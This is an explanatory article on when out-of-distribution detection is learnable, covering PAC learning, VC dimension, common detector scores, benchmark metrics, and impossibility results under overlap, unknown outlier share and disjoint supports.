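# When Out-of-Distribution Detection Can Be Learned

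## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what would it mean to learn it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the source of a machine-learning model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network can only label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog, and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. A safer system would classify the cats and dogs correctly and flag the airplane as neither, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over.

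Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. In practice, people define OOD differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, reserves "OOD" for images of new classes. It counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the right answer is still "dog", even though the photograph comes, strictly speaking, from a different distribution than sharp ones. Its formal definition also requires nearly all the OOD probability mass to lie where the ID distribution has almost none, so ID and OOD inputs are cleanly separated by definition. The theory below treats this separation as an optional assumption.

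### Learning with both classes in view

The usual framework for asking whether something can be learned is PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives a sample of correctly labeled points, drawn independently from some distribution, and picks a rule from a fixed set of candidates called the hypothesis class. "Approximately correct" means that the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new points from the same distribution. "Probably" means that the learner picks such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, since the sample may be unrepresentative. The class is learnable if some sample size, depending only on ε and δ, is enough for every distribution and every true rule in the class.

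*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates this with the concept of a man of "medium build", who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, the concept is a rectangle. The learner knows that it is a rectangle but not where the sides are, and draws the tightest box around the medium-build men in its sample. This box always lies inside the true rectangle, so it can err only in the margin between them. Take a strip along each side of the true rectangle that holds a share ε/4 of the population. If the sample has a point in each of the four strips, the margin holds less than ε of the population. The probability that a given strip is still empty after m draws is at most (1 − ε/4)^m. Summing over the four strips shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) draws are enough to keep the probability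 of any empty strip to at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 351 men, whatever the distribution of weight and height in the population.

For general classes, learnability depends on the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, the class can no longer produce every labelling, and the number it can produce grows polynomially with the sample size instead of doubling with each point. The chance that any one bad rule fits the whole sample by luck shrinks exponentially, which outpaces the polynomial growth, so a rule that fits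 a large enough sample is probably a good one. Blumer and colleagues showed that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Their general bound is looser than the one for the tightest box (about 5,100 examples for rectangles at the same ε and δ), but it applies to any rule that fits the sample.

### Taking one class away

OOD detection resembles binary classification with the labels "ID" and "OOD", except that the training sample contains no outliers. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe OOD detection as broadly equivalent to PAC learning with the data of one label filtered out.

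Sometimes the lack of outliers in the training data does no harm. Suppose the medium-build men are the ID data and every outlier lies outside the true rectangle. The tightest-box learner never used the other men, so it works just as well without them. With 351 ID examples, its box passes no outliers and, with probability 95%, flags at most 5% of ID inputs.

Suppose instead that the ID data are spread evenly over the whole chart except for one small rectangle, and that all the outliers fall inside that rectangle. The VC dimension is still 4, and with labelled examples of both kinds, drawing the tightest box around the outliers would work. Learning from ID data alone fails because, whatever the sample size, the hole can be so small that the sample looks just like one from a chart with its hole somewhere else. A detector that flags few ID inputs has to pass nearly the whole chart, probably including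 the hole. Averaged over possible positions of the hole, its false alarm rate (the probability of flagging an ID input) and its miss rate (the probability of passing an outlier) add up to about one, which is no better than flagging at random.

So a finite VC dimension is not enough here. The box worked because of an assumption about where outliers can be, and the theory needs a way to state such assumptions.

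### Domains, risk and the outlier share

A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. A domain space is the set of domains that the learner must handle. The learner is given the domain space but not which domain in it produced the training data. In the first rectangle problem, the domain space contained every domain whose ID data lie inside some rectangle and whose outliers lie outside it.

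At test time a fraction π of the inputs, the outlier share, comes from the OOD distribution and the rest from the ID distribution. A detector's ID risk is its expected loss on ID inputs, and its OOD risk is its expected loss on outliers. The overall risk is the weighted sum

$$R(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

If each mistake has a loss of 1 and the detector only has to separate ID from OOD, the ID risk is the false alarm rate and the OOD risk is the miss rate. If the detector must also classify, as in the cat-and-dog case, the candidates can output one extra label for "outlier", and calling a cat a dog also adds to the ID risk.

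The training sample contains no outliers, so it carries no information about π. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and outliers are uniform on the interval from 1 to 3. The detector then only has to decide what to do between 1 and 2, where the two overlap. Passing inputs in the overlap misses half the outliers, for a risk of π/2, and flagging them raises a false alarm on half the ID inputs, for a risk of (1 − π)/2. At π = 0.1, the risk is 0.05 for passing and 0.45 for flagging. At π = 0.9, these risks are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner that commits to either rule has a risk of 0.45 for one of the two values of π, and a compromise that flags half of the overlap has a risk of 0.25 for both. Even knowing both distributions exactly would not help, because the better rule depends on π.

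This trouble goes away when the candidates include a detector that makes no errors (the realizable case), because a perfect detector is best at every π. Garov and Chaudhuri treat π as known in their definitions. They prove that this assumption makes no difference in the realizable case, and they note that in other cases it can make detection learnable even when the two distributions overlap, meaning that both put mass on the same region. But few users know their π, and it can change from one week to the next, so the stricter requirement that a detector do well at every π seems to me the sensible default.

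### The definition of learnability

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first formal treatment along these lines and won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives two definitions of learnability, one for risk and one for ranking.

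Fix a domain space and a hypothesis class H. OOD detection is learnable under risk if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where S is a sample of n labelled ID examples. The bracket is the gap between the risk of the detector that the algorithm returns and the lowest risk that any candidate could reach. To deal with the unknown outlier share, Fang and colleagues also define strong learnability, where the same bound has to hold for all values of π at once. They then prove that the two notions coincide when the domain space allows every pair to occur with every π below 1, and they work with such spaces from there on.

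This notion is uniform because the same sequence ε(n) must work for every domain in the space, so a single sample size is enough for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri state the uniform version with ε and δ, as in ordinary PAC learning, and add a weaker, non-uniform version. In the weaker version, the algorithm must still stop and return a good detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the domain, with no common limit.

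The other definition drops the yes-or-no decision. Many detectors produce a score r(x), higher for inputs that look more like ID data, and leave the cut-off for later. The AUC of a score is the probability that it ranks a random ID input x above a random outlier x′, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}(r) = P\big(r(x) > r(x')\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x) = r(x')\big).$$

Detection is learnable under AUC if an algorithm's expected AUC comes within ε(n) of the best AUC achievable by a given class of scores, again for every domain in the space. This definition does not include the share of outliers, because AUC compares one ID input with one outlier, however rare outliers are.

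Both definitions depend on the domain space and the hypothesis class H, and the choice of either can make the question trivial. If H contains a single detector, the algorithm returns it and the gap is zero, so detection is "learnable" even if that detector flags nothing. If the domain space contains a single pair and H has a perfect detector for it, the algorithm can return that detector without looking at the data. But if the space contains every possible pair, learning under risk is impossible for any class whose members disagree about what to flag. Ordinary PAC learning allows every distribution, so learnability depends only on the hypothesis class. A claim that OOD detection is learnable must also specify the domain space.

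### The scores that detectors threshold

Most detectors in use are add-ons to a trained classifier. The classifier turns an input x into a vector of features φ(x), the features into one number per class (the logits $f_c(x)$), and the logits into probabilities through the softmax, $p(c\mid x) = e^{f_c(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Each score below reduces the output of one of these stages to a single number.

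The maximum softmax probability is $\max_c p(c\mid x)$, the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUC of 90%.

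*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the energy score, which in its simplest form is $\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$. This is strictly the negative energy, so a higher score means the input is more ID-like. The score reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax probabilities don't. If a cat photograph gets logits of 12 and 7 and an airplane gets 2 and −3, the top probability is 0.993 for both, but the energy scores are about 12 and 2. Energy remains a standard component of detection methods. *TriScore* (2026), for example, computes it after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes receive large logits whatever the input.

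The Mahalanobis score works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one shared covariance matrix Σ, and score an input by its closeness to the nearest class mean, with distance measured relative to the spread of the data:

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x)-\mu_c).$$

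This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their own features and rejected it. Their nearest-neighbour score doesn't require it. They scale every feature vector to length one, find the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example (k = 50 in their experiments on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10), and use the negative of that distance as the score.

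A detector then flags every input whose score falls below a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ID data pass, which corresponds to a false alarm limit α of 5%. ID data are enough to set the threshold, but not to predict how many outliers will pass, which depends on whether outliers get low scores. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the ID data with an AUC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

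### How benchmarks count errors

Benchmarks report the AUC as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the ranking probability defined above. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is the same whichever of the two groups is called positive.

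The choice of positive class does affect the other common number, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). Most papers that propose methods, including those by Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, call ID inputs positive. Their FPR95 is therefore the miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5%. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), also treats ID as positive in its description of AUROC. Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD as positive in version 1.5, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The two can differ widely. If ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, the same detector has an FPR95 of 43% with ID as positive and 90% with OOD as positive. Its AUROC is 0.81 either way.

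Neither metric depends on π, so results are comparable, but they don't show how many false alarms a user would see for each real outlier. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and the false alarm rate is 5%, a detector that catches every outlier raises about fifty false alarms for each one. Both metrics also measure performance on a single domain, which pairs one ID dataset with one set of outliers that the benchmark's designers chose. Learnability requires good performance on every domain in the space, including those without a test set.

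## Why is detection impossible when outliers may come from anywhere?

A detector has to accept most ID inputs, so it also accepts any outlier that falls among them. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it accepts a region that holds 95% of the ID data. If outliers may come from any distribution, they may all fall in that region, and the detector would then miss every one. The theorems below make this precise and show that the problem remains with a better score, with unlimited ID data, and when AUC replaces risk as the measure of success.

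### Every score has a blind spot

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) treat detection as a hypothesis test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from the ID distribution P, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. The test computes a score φ(x) and flags x if the score is below a threshold. To rule out poor estimation as the cause of failure, they let the score use the exact density of P. They prove that for almost any score there is a Q, different from P, whose samples the test flags exactly as often as ID inputs. This holds at every threshold, so the AUC against Q is 0.5.

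In the proof, an input is drawn from P in two steps: first a score is drawn from the distribution of scores under P, then an input is drawn from those with that score. Q keeps the first step but changes the second, so it differs from P but has the same distribution of scores. The construction needs only a positive probability of drawing a score that more than one input could have produced. This condition is easy to meet for images, because an image consists of thousands of numbers and a score is one number.

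Suppose the ID inputs are darts thrown at a board, with a symmetric Gaussian spread around the center. The log-density of a dart then depends only on its distance from the center. Suppose the outliers have the same distribution of distances, but all lie on a horizontal line running right from the center. A detector that flags the 5% of ID darts with the lowest density flags only 5% of these outliers too. But flagging every dart on the line would catch all the outliers and raise no false alarms, because an ID dart has zero probability of landing exactly there.

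Zhang and colleagues describe such a Q as collapsing the level sets of P, the sets of inputs with equal density. For example, all six faces of a fair die have the same log-probability, so a die that always lands on six gets the same score on every roll as a fair one. Anyone who saw twenty sixes in a row could tell the die was loaded, but an OOD detector has to judge each input separately, and the scores of twenty rolls would be no more informative than the score of one.

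A score that gives every input its own value doesn't meet the condition of the proposition, but it can still rank inputs no better than chance. Suppose the ID inputs are a, b and c, equally likely, with scores 1, 2 and 3, and every outlier is b. A random ID input outscores the outlier a third of the time and ties with it a third of the time. Ties count half, so the AUC is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5, even though the ID and outlier scores have different distributions.

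A different score can catch any particular Q, but it will do worse against some other distribution. If two detectors have the same false alarm rate and each flags some points that the other doesn't, then the first will catch every outlier and the second will catch none when the outliers fall only where the first alone raises a flag. Other outliers reverse the result. Even the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score against the Q it was built for, loses power against other distributions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only after someone has specified which outliers matter.

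*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends the proposition to several kinds of outlier. It divides the inputs that share a score into two sets, each with positive probability. Shifting some probability from one set to the other gives an outlier distribution Q₁, and shifting a different amount gives Q₂. P, Q₁ and Q₂ differ but have the same score distribution, so the score can neither detect the outliers nor tell the two kinds apart. Telling them apart matters when the right response depends on the kind of outlier, for example if corrupted images should be discarded but images of a new class should be added to the next training set.

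Their experiments show a milder version of this. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they tested detectors on five kinds of outlier: adversarially altered images, mirror images, partly blacked-out images, butterflies and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis score separated outliers from ID data with an average AUC of 0.84. But a small network given only this score, and trained on labelled examples of each kind, identified the kind correctly just 50% of the time. Given the scores of all the standard detectors, it was correct 71% of the time. Unlike the outliers in the proposition, these had scores that differed from those of ID data, but the experiment shows that a single score discards information that several scores partly retain. Using more scores leaves fewer outlier distributions undetectable but doesn't eliminate them, because the construction of Q also works for a list of scores, as long as different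 inputs can share the same list.

The proposition does not rule out learning. It shows that for any fixed score there is a Q on which that score fails, but a learner may choose its detector after seeing the training data. Learnability is also a weaker requirement than perfect detection, because it is defined relative to the best candidate for the domain. Fang and colleagues show that learning fails even by this weaker standard.

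### One detector for every outlier share

Their argument starts from a condition that every learnable problem must meet, the linear condition under risk. For every domain and every outlier share π below 1,

$$\inf_{h\in H} R^{\pi}(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\pi}(h)$ is the risk of detector h when the outlier share is π. On the right, one detector may minimise the ID risk and another the OOD risk. On the left, a single detector has to deal with both. The two sides are equal only if some candidate comes as close as we like to the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk at the same time.

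A plot of risk against π shows why learning requires this. The risk of any fixed detector is a straight line that starts at its ID risk when π = 0 and ends at its OOD risk when π = 1. The best achievable risk at each π is the lower edge of all these lines. This edge can be straight, or it can bulge upwards in the middle when different detectors are best at different π.

Since ID data carry no information about π, the learner's choice of detector can't depend on π, and the learner's risk, averaged over samples, is also a straight line in π. Learnability requires this line to come within ε(n) of the lower edge at every π, with ε(n) shrinking to zero as the sample grows. Straight lines can only converge to a straight line, so the lower edge must be straight, which is the linear condition.

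When the edge bends, the cause is usually overlap between the ID and outlier distributions. In the previous section's example, ID inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and outliers are uniform on [1, 3]. If the candidates are the detectors that flag everything above a threshold t, then for t between 1 and 2 the false alarm rate is (2 − t)/2 and the miss rate is (t − 1)/2.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Risk at π = 0.1 | Risk at π = 0.5 | Risk at π = 0.9 |
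|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| t = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| t = 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Best achievable | | | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Linear condition requires | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest ID risk is zero (at t = 2) and so is the lowest OOD risk (at t = 1), so the linear condition requires a best risk of zero at every π. The actual best risk is the smaller of π/2 and (1 − π)/2, which peaks at 0.25 when π = 0.5. The false alarm and miss rates add up to 0.5 for every threshold in the table, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. If the false alarm rate is that high, the detector's risk exceeds the best by about that rate when outliers are very rare. If the miss rate is that high, the same happens when nearly everything is an outlier. Setting t = 1.5 makes the largest gap from the best risk as small as possible, but that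 gap is still 0.25, and at π = 0.1 and π = 0.9 the detector's risk is five times the best achievable.

Fang and colleagues prove that when the domain space contains a single pair of distributions, mixed with every possible proportion π of outliers, detection is learnable if and only if the linear condition holds. If the condition is violated and the proportion of outliers is unknown, a learner fails even when the outlier distribution is known exactly.

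Overlap blocks learning because the best way to treat the overlap region changes with π. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test is free of error when outliers can fall within the ID support, and every detector in the example does make mistakes. But unavoidable mistakes don't rule out learnability, which is measured after subtracting the best achievable risk.

The general result assumes that the ID and OOD distributions of some domain overlap, and that the candidates can bring the ID risk and the OOD risk to zero separately. The right-hand side of the linear condition is then zero at every π, but the left-hand side is positive whenever π is strictly between 0 and 1, because passing inputs in the overlap misses outliers and flagging them raises false alarms. The condition therefore fails, and OOD detection is not learnable under risk.

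This leads to the impossibility theorem for the total space, the domain space that contains every pair of distributions. OOD detection in the total space is not learnable under risk for any hypothesis class in which at least two candidates disagree about whether to flag some input. The proof uses an input x that one candidate passes and another flags, and a domain in which every ID input and every outlier is x. The class label of x in this domain can be set to the label the passing candidate gives it, so that candidate has zero ID risk, while the candidate that flags x has zero OOD risk. But at π = 0.5, every detector is wrong half the time.

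The total space includes domains where the outliers are identical to the training data, so the theorem holds, but excluding only those domains isn't enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, including those that threshold the network's softmax or energy score, one domain with any overlap is sufficient to prevent learning under risk, provided that π is unknown and the only task is to separate ID from OOD. These classes are flexible enough to include a detector that accepts every input and another that flags every input, so they can always bring each of the two risks to zero separately, which is the second condition of the general result.

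The proviso about the task means the proof does not cover detectors that must also sort ID inputs into overlapping classes, because no candidate then has zero ID risk. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases of this kind, even though ID inputs and outliers overlap.

### Ranking instead of deciding

AUC doesn't depend on π, so it avoids the problem for the single pair in the table. The score r(x) = −x reaches the highest possible AUC for that pair, 0.875. A learner that knows the pair can return this score and leave the choice of t to someone who knows π.

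But AUC still depends on where the outliers are, and the ID sample contains no information about that either. Let I be the ID distribution, and let O₁ and O₂ be two OOD distributions that the learner must be ready for. The linear condition under AUC says that for every weight w between 0 and 1,

$$\sup_{r} \text{AUC}(r;\, I,\, wO_1 + (1-w)O_2) = w\,\sup_{r} \text{AUC}(r;\, I,\, O_1) + (1-w)\,\sup_{r} \text{AUC}(r;\, I,\, O_2),$$

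where each supremum is the best AUC that the given class of scores can achieve. Under risk, the mixture was between ID inputs and outliers. Here it is between two kinds of outlier.

The AUC of a fixed score against a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of its AUCs against each kind. The learner receives the same ID data whether the outliers will come from O₁ or O₂, so the score it returns can't depend on which. If detection is learnable, that score's AUC comes arbitrarily close to the best possible against each, so its AUC against the mixture approaches the weighted average of the two best AUCs, which is the right-hand side. No score can exceed this average, because it would have to exceed the best AUC against O₁ or O₂. The two sides must therefore be equal.

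The impossibility theorem for AUC applies to any class of scores in which two members rank some pair of inputs, x and x′, in opposite orders. Fang and colleagues prove it with a domain space in which half the ID inputs are x and half are x′, and the outliers are either all x or all x′. If the outliers are all x, the best score ranks x′ higher. An ID input then scores above an outlier if it is x′ and ties if it is x, so the AUC is 0.75. If the outliers are all x′, the opposite ranking has an AUC of 0.75. But an equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier is identical to the ID distribution, so every score has an AUC of 0.5 against it, whereas the linear condition would require 0.75.

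A score that ranks x′ higher has an AUC of 0.75 if the outliers are x and 0.25 if they are x′. A score that ranks them equally has an AUC of 0.5 in both cases. The two AUCs always add up to 1, so in at least one case the learner's AUC is at least 0.25 below the best possible, no matter how many ID examples it has.

The numbers are the same when inputs never repeat exactly, for example if ID inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and outliers are uniform on either [0, 1] or [1, 2]. More generally, AUC learning fails if two possible OOD distributions, O₁ and O₂, each overlap a part of the ID data that the other does not, and the class of scores contains the best possible score against each. The best score against O₁ must rank the part that only O₁ overlaps below the part that only O₂ overlaps, and the best score against O₂ must do the opposite.

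Overlap is therefore less of an obstacle to learning under AUC than under risk. Because π is unknown, one overlapping pair can be enough to rule out learning under risk. Ruling it out under AUC takes at least two possible kinds of outlier that require conflicting rankings, and the total space contains many of these.

### What changes if the outlier share is known?

Under risk, much of the difficulty comes from not knowing π, which is why some domain spaces with overlap become learnable under the definitions of Garov and Chaudhuri, where the learner knows π. In the plot of risk against π, the learner's line then only has to touch the lower edge at one value of π, rather than follow it all the way along.

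In the interval example, a learner that knows π is 0.1 returns t = 2. Its risk of 0.05 is the lowest achievable, so the gap is zero and the definition is satisfied, but the detector misses half of all outliers. Learnability with a known π guarantees the best achievable risk, and when outliers are rare, a detector with that risk can miss many of them. As an extreme case, suppose the hypothesis class contains only two detectors, one that passes everything and one that flags everything. With 0–1 loss and no classes to predict, their risks are π and 1 − π in every domain. A learner that knows π can pick the better one without any data, so detection is learnable even in the total space, although neither detector can distinguish outliers from other data.

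If a perfect detector is among the candidates, knowing π makes no difference. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this using the fact that a small enough total risk forces both the ID risk and the OOD risk to be small. At π = 0.1, for instance, a total risk below 0.001 keeps the miss rate below 1% and the false alarm rate below about 0.11%, and a detector with those rates has low risk at any π. When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, the total risk can't get close to zero, so this argument fails, and the best detector for one π can do badly if π changes after deployment.

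Even a learner that knows π doesn't know where the outliers are. Suppose the ID data is divided evenly among 100 cells, all the outliers fall in one of those cells, and π is fixed at 0.1. A detector that flags only the right cell has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The learner knows π and may know the ID distribution perfectly, but it doesn't know which cell is the right one. If it flags nothing, its risk is 0.1. If it flags one cell at random, it usually picks the wrong one, and its risk averages 0.108. Each further cell adds another 0.008, so the learner does best by flagging nothing, which leaves it 0.091 above the best achievable risk. With more cells, the gap approaches π. The total space therefore remains unlearnable at a known π for a class of detectors that can pick out any one cell, however many cells there are. The underlying reason, according to Garov and Chaudhuri, is that too many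 different domains are consistent with the same ID sample, and no single detector has low risk on all of them.

Every counterexample in this section since the darts and dice relies on outliers that fall where ID inputs also fall, so their importance depends on how often this overlap occurs and how much harm it does. Garov and Chaudhuri doubt that errors in an overlap region always matter. Even someone who knows both distributions can't be certain whether such an input is ID or OOD, and a deterministic classifier gives identical inputs the same output wherever they came from. This is reassuring if the right answer depends only on the input, but less so if it also depends on the source. A resting heart rate of 70 is normal for an adult but low for a newborn, and a classifier trained on adults and given only the heart rate will label it normal for both.

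Fang and colleagues suspect that overlap occurs in some near-OOD problems, where ID inputs and outliers have similar content or style. Zhang and colleagues consider overlap implausible for many of the dataset pairs used as tests. For example, CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of animals and vehicles, and they would not expect even an infinite sample from its distribution to include a picture of a house number. The proofs based on overlap don't apply to pairs like that.

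## Does it help if outliers never overlap with normal data?

When the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a detector that accepts every input in the ID support and flags everything else makes no errors at any π. If this detector is among the candidates, the linear condition holds and the argument from overlap no longer applies. But the learner has to find the detector from a finite sample of ID data, which does not show where the ID support ends.

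Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 cells, chosen at random, are ID and the rest are OOD. ID inputs are spread evenly over the ID cells and outliers over the OOD cells, and π = 0.5, so every cell receives the same share of test inputs. The learner is given all this except which cells are ID, along with ID examples from 100 different cells. It should accept those 100. Of the other 1,900 cells, 900 are ID and 1,000 are OOD, and the sample doesn't distinguish them. Flagging them all misjudges 900 of the 2,000 cells, for a risk of 0.45, while accepting them all gives a risk of 0.5. Each unseen cell is slightly more likely to be OOD than ID, so flagging is the better choice for each, and no rule has an average risk below 0.45. A detector that ignores the data has a risk of 0.5.

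More data would help. After about 2,300 draws, the learner would have seen about 900 of the ID cells, and its risk would fall to 0.05. With two million cells, however, reaching the same risk would take about 2.3 million draws, and disjointness doesn't limit the number of cells.

### A limited set of candidates

The separate space is the domain space that contains every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable under risk in this space if the hypothesis class meets three conditions:

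- For every input, at least one candidate flags it.
- The candidates have a finite VC dimension when only their choice between ID and OOD counts.
- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a candidate can accept.

The first condition matters because learnability is defined relative to the best candidate. If no candidate flags a certain input, even the best one misses outliers there, so missing them doesn't count against the learner. Detectors built from fully connected neural networks typically meet all three conditions, unless the input space is finite, which the next section covers.

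A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but here it contributes to the failure. Suppose each candidate accepts one interval on a line, so the VC dimension is 2. The ID inputs are 1 and 3, equally likely, and every outlier is 2. The interval from 1 to 3 raises no false alarms, and an interval that contains only 1 misses no outliers, but no interval does both. The lowest achievable risk is the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2, but the linear condition requires it to be zero. The condition can therefore fail without overlap, because no candidate separates the two distributions.

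The same thing happens to any class that meets the first condition and has VC dimension d, if one candidate accepts d + 2 points. Suppose one of these points is always ID, any subset of the other d + 1 is ID as well, and all the outliers are at one of the remaining points. Some candidate accepts all the ID points and some candidate flags the outlier, so the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both zero. The learner has no information about which remaining point holds the outliers, so to succeed in every case it must eventually return a candidate that accepts the ID points and flags all the remaining ones. If it could do this for every subset, the class could label d + 1 points in every possible way, which contradicts its VC dimension.

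Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUC. They assume that for every input, some score in the class ranks that input below all others, and that the comparisons r(x) > r(x′) have a finite VC dimension d. Detection is then not learnable under AUC in the separate space if there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 4 that is several hundred, far fewer than the number of possible images. If all the outliers are at a single point, some score ranks that point last and has an AUC of 1. The learner has no information about which point it is, so it needs one score that ranks the whole ID support above everything else, and a limited class can't do this for every possible support.

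Garov and Chaudhuri observe that the risk theorem relies on the candidates being too inexpressive. A larger class of candidates does not guarantee learning, because learning failed in the cell example even with no restriction on the detector.

### Allowing every detector

Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner return any detector and ask how much data it needs. Uniform learnability, as before, requires one sample size that works for every domain. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm determine when to stop sampling, provided it stops with probability 1 on every domain.

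When the hypothesis class contains every detector, its VC dimension is infinite and no longer informative. Garov and Chaudhuri define a VC dimension for the domain space instead. A domain space shatters a set of inputs if, for every division of the set into two parts, some domain has exactly the first part in its ID support and exactly the second in its OOD support. The space's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The separate space has infinite VC dimension because its domains can divide any finite set of points between ID and OOD in any way.

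Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that a domain space with infinite VC dimension is not uniformly learnable if it is closed under mass shifting. A space is closed under mass shifting if, whenever it contains a domain, it also contains every domain with the same two supports, however the probability is distributed within them.

The proof generalises the cell example. Suppose the learner draws N examples. Take 3N points that the space shatters, make 2N of them ID at random and the other N OOD, and spread nearly all the probability evenly within each group. The sample covers at most half of the ID points. Flagging every unseen point costs at least (1 − π)/2 in false alarms, and passing them all costs π in misses. The unseen points all look alike to the learner, so no mixture of the two does better on average. The average risk is therefore at least

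$$\min\{\pi,\ (1-\pi)/2\},$$

and at least one of the domains must be this bad. At π = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, even though a perfect detector exists for every domain and the learner knows π.

The bound was higher in the cell example because the sample covered only a tenth of the ID cells. Using more points for the same N pushes the bound towards the smaller of π and 1 − π. A learner can achieve that value without any data by passing everything when π is below one half and flagging everything otherwise.

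Garov and Chaudhuri extend the theorem to distributions with a continuous density. Such distributions can't concentrate on single points, so they replace the points with small separate regions.

### One missing number

Labels would not have solved the problem in the cell example. With 50 labelled cells of each kind, 950 ID cells and 950 OOD cells would remain unseen, and the risk would be 0.475. An arbitrary arrangement of cells is as hard for ordinary classification as for OOD detection. When the VC dimension is small, however, ordinary classification is easy but OOD detection can still be hard.

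An example in Garov and Chaudhuri's appendix shows this. The ID inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n except one number m, all equally likely. (They also add a thin tail of larger numbers, which makes little difference.) Every outlier is m. The learner knows neither n nor m. A perfect detector flags m and accepts everything else. The class of detectors that flag a single number has VC dimension 1, because none of them flags two numbers. The domain space also has VC dimension 1.

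Labelled examples of both kinds make the task trivial, because a single outlier in the sample reveals m. If 10% of the examples are outliers, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. A learner trained only on ID data never sees m. If n is 2,000, about 1,200 of the numbers remain unseen after 1,000 examples, and m could be any of them. Flagging them all gives a false alarm rate of about 61%, and flagging none misses every outlier. For any sample size, some n is large enough to leave the learner in this position, so detection is not uniformly learnable.

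The missing-number example also disproves a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It states that if a hypothesis class is learnable in ordinary classification, OOD detection with that class is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, one candidate comes arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk in every domain with that ID distribution. In the example, each ID distribution is paired with just one outlier, m, so the candidate that flags m is perfect and the condition holds. The class has VC dimension 1, so it is learnable in ordinary classification, yet no learner succeeds uniformly at OOD detection. Compatibility guarantees that a good detector exists for each ID distribution, but the learner has only a sample, which many ID distributions could have produced.

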